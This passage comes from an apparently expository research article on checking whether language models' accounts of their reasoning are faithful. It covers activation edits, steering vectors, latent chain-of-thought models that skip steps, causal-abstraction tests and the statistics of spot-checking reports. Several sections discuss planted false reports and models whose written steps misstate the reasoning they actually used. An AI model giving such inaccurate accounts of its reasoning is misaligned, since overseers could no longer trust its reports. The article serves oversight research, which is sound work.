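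They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the square and the bit after every move. Then they changed the model's internal value for a bit it had just written, without changing the text:

$$h \leftarrow h + P\,(\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{original}})$$

Each μ is the average hidden state for one value of the bit, and P keeps only the part of the difference between the two averages that lies along 16 directions associated with the bit. If the model reasons from this internal value, its next bit should match the result of applying the upcoming move to the flipped state.

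It was, in 80% of cases under one set of rules (Q8) and 91% under another (D8). Edits in 16 random directions produced that result about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the upcoming move, the model's next bit changed to match, so the edit hadn't just inserted an answer. In another control, they copied in a hidden state from a run where the next bit had been the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8.

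These runs also contain planted false reports, although Shih and colleagues don't present them that way. After the edit, the text still shows the original bit, but the model usually continues from the flipped one. A reader who took the written steps as an account of the reasoning would then be wrong about the state the model used for the next step.

The effect lasted over later moves. The researchers let the model write its own steps and kept the runs that were correct up to the edit. Under D8, the model followed the altered path about 86% of the time at each of the next three states, and in 85% of final answers. Under Q8, 72% of final answers followed the altered path. This persistence is weaker evidence than the first altered step, because once the model has written a bit that follows from the edit, it can continue from the text without the altered hidden state.

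Knowing the rules also made it possible to detect a false rejection. Under D8, an edit along only the strongest of the 16 directions failed, and even pushed the model towards the wrong bit. Adding the second direction made the edit work. A researcher who had taken the strongest direction to be "the hidden bit" would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the bit.

### The right output from an unnatural state

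The team next tested a common form of steering, which averages the outputs of influential attention heads and adds the result to a hidden state. On the Q8 task, it produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the targeted edit, so the two would have looked similar if the team had scored only the next bit. But at most 13% of the added vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the bit. The steering didn't directly create the usual representation of the bit, though later layers may have converted it into that form.

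They then tested ordinary tasks: changing present-tense verbs to the past tense with Qwen2.5 7B, and translating English into Spanish with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples. The researchers hid the task by shuffling the answers among the examples, then tried to restore the right answer by editing the final position. They compared the gain from each edit with the gain from patching that position with states from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

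| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the state from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Add the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to natural size | 1% | 2% |

Patching in the state that the model produces when it can see the task did almost nothing. Steering worked, but the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a steering vector made for another task did slightly better (67%) than the one for the past tense. The steering result is therefore poor evidence that the model represented the past-tense task where the vector was added. The natural representation may still exist, spread over several layers or over earlier positions, which the patch left unchanged. Shih and colleagues selected one setting per model because steering worked well there, so their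 results don't show how common the problem is.

A small network from Grant and colleagues shows that even a plain difference of means can wake an idle pathway. Its state has four numbers, and it answers "A" if any of three units is active. One of those units computes

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and stays at zero for every natural input. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B into an A, we add the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network duly answers "A". But the last number is now −0.5, when it is always 0 or 1 in natural states. That makes $u_3$ equal to 0.5, and the other two units stay at zero. The answer came entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising a real A.

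### Which steps do latent thoughts carry?

Knowing the correct intermediate values of a task doesn't tell us which of them a model calculates. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* investigated this with small CODI models on a sequence of multiplications:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 10 and 7, the steps are 3, then 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, then 31 × 7 + 1 = 218, which leaves 18.

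On problems of this length, the intermediate value (31 here) was readable in all six latent thoughts. The last input did not pass through them. When the researchers corrupted it, restoring the latent thoughts recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the answer position could recover all of it. So a report such as "I worked out 31, then multiplied by 7 and added 1" would be right about the steps, but the latent thoughts handle only the first. When problems had one more multiplication, both intermediate values appeared in most training runs.

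In problems with four or more multiplications, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. The arithmetic helps explain how the model can still answer correctly. If the first input is 8 instead of 3, the second step is 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which also leaves a remainder of 31. Multiplying by 10 has erased the difference between 3 and 8, so the rest of the calculation no longer depends on it. This happens whenever an input shares a factor with the modulus, the number we divide by, and never happens if the modulus is prime. With prime moduli, the readable intermediate values disappeared on the longer problems and accuracy fell sharply. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, CODI got 91% right with modulus 48 and 8% with modulus 47. A model that wrote out its steps got 100% and 91%, respectively.

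Suppose such a model could talk, and described all eight intermediate values of a nine-step problem. Every value could be correct, but the account would still be false for most of the steps if the model had skipped them. Checking only the values wouldn't reveal this. The evidence for skipped steps isn't conclusive, because a value can be present in a format that the readout misses.

The swaps between pairs of short problems, described earlier, also give a rough estimate of how often a test would reject a true report. If the model uses the intermediate value, a test at the marker that opens the latent phase would wrongly reject about 10% of true reports, and a test at the fifth latent thought would reject more than 99%. An attention experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers stopped the answer position from reading any latent thought except the fifth, the model still got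 47% right, so the fifth thought holds a usable copy of the value. Swapping it rarely changes the answer because the model can use the earlier copies.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give this kind of test a formal basis. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and then the third. On (1, 2, 3), the claimed algorithm gets 3 and then 6. On (4, 5, 6), its first sum is 9. Putting that 9 into the first calculation gives

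$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$$

An interchange intervention is the corresponding patch in the network. It moves the hidden state that supposedly holds the first sum from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the claim is true, the output should be 12. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can match each of its variables to a part of the network so that corresponding interventions always give the same output. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs of inputs to check for the first sum. Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this share as a measure of how closely the algorithm fits the network.

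If the network instead added the last two numbers first, the same patch would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12, so this pair can't distinguish the two accounts. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the original account predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 13. A high score on pairs where rival accounts make the same prediction is therefore no reason to prefer one of them.

Testers can easily produce an account they know is false by using a network that can't do the task, since such a network has no correct method to describe. When Sutter and colleagues put no restrictions on how hidden states were translated into steps, they could match an algorithm to networks with random weights and to small trained models that couldn't solve the Mary-and-John task. Any new translation method should have to find no match in networks like these before anyone trusts it on a working one.

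### From planted cases to natural ones

Error rates measured on planted cases may not apply to ordinary reasoning. The multiplication models had three layers and learned one kind of problem. Each of their intermediate values was a single number with 49 obvious substitutes. A large model deciding whether a contract is fair may use considerations that have no short name and no clear substitute.

Planting a step can also make it unusually easy to test. In the grid task, the hidden bit was perfectly readable in every version of the model because it was in the text. But the edit worked only in the version that had learned to write the state after each move. In the original model and in one trained only on final answers, the result stayed at chance. The training created the representation that the test found. A low error rate on such a model may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on a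 model that nobody has trained to keep its steps in order.

Some evidence suggests that learning to report planted causes helps with natural ones. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent was Macbeth, who chose between flats using fixed weights for features such as ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training text and couldn't be guessed from common sense. The models' reported weights still had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models.

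Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't planted. These results are encouraging, but they concern learning to report and come from two models released in 2024. Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights from the models' choices and didn't alter any hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that an intervention's error rates would transfer too.

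Planting several kinds of step in tasks of increasing difficulty is a sensible way to check whether the error rates stay stable. If a test wrongly rejects 10% of true reports on short sums and 60% on long ones, 10% is not a safe estimate for contracts.

### If researchers can find the state, why ask the model?

To test whether a model used "spider", researchers need to find "spider" in its hidden states. If they can, the model's account of its reasoning may seem redundant, since they could read the steps directly.

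Finding a named state is much easier than discovering which states matter. A report narrows thousands of possible concepts to a few, and it may suggest how they fit together ("I found the animal, then counted its legs"). Researchers can treat it as a hypothesis and test the steps it names. The report can be useful for this even if the model made a lucky guess instead of consulting its own states, but only if it suggests better hypotheses than methods that take less effort, such as reading the top words from the Jacobian lens or asking another model to guess.

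Researchers can also collect a report for every answer, while careful interventions take too much work to run that often. They could use interventions to check a random sample of reports, then use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. The objection still partly holds, because they can only sample from reports they are able to test. Reports about states that nobody can find would be the most valuable, and spot checks can't show whether those reports are accurate.

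#### What 50 clean checks would show

Suppose a fraction p of a model's reports are false, and the test always catches a false one. The chance that 50 random checks all pass is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1 - p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

Fifty checks without a failure put the failure rate below about 6%. Getting below 1% would take 299 such checks. A single failure among the 50 would raise the limit to about 9%.

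If the test accepts a fraction a of false reports, the limit becomes 0.058/(1 − a). A test that accepts half of them gives a limit of about 12%, and one that accepts all of them gives no limit. Researchers therefore need planted false reports to measure a before they start spot-checking.

Wrongly rejected reports cause a more practical problem. The invented test in the first table rejects 20% of true reports, so even a perfectly truthful model would pass 50 checks in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts. Researchers would have to correct for the known error rates instead. If q is the share of reports that pass and b is the share of true reports that the test rejects, then

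$$p = \frac{1 - b - q}{1 - b - a}$$

If 33 of the 50 reports pass, q is 0.66, and the estimated share of false reports is (0.8 − 0.66)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 20%. With only 50 checks, the plausible range is about 1% to 39%, and uncertainty about the error rates would widen it.

These limits apply only to the population the researchers sampled. Fifty checks of claims like "I worked out that it was a spider" support the same model's other claims that name an intermediate fact on similar questions, but not claims like "I ignored the user's opinion" or "I weighed both sides". If the test's real error rate is higher on natural reports than on planted ones, the true limit is also higher, and researchers can't estimate how much higher from the 50 checks.
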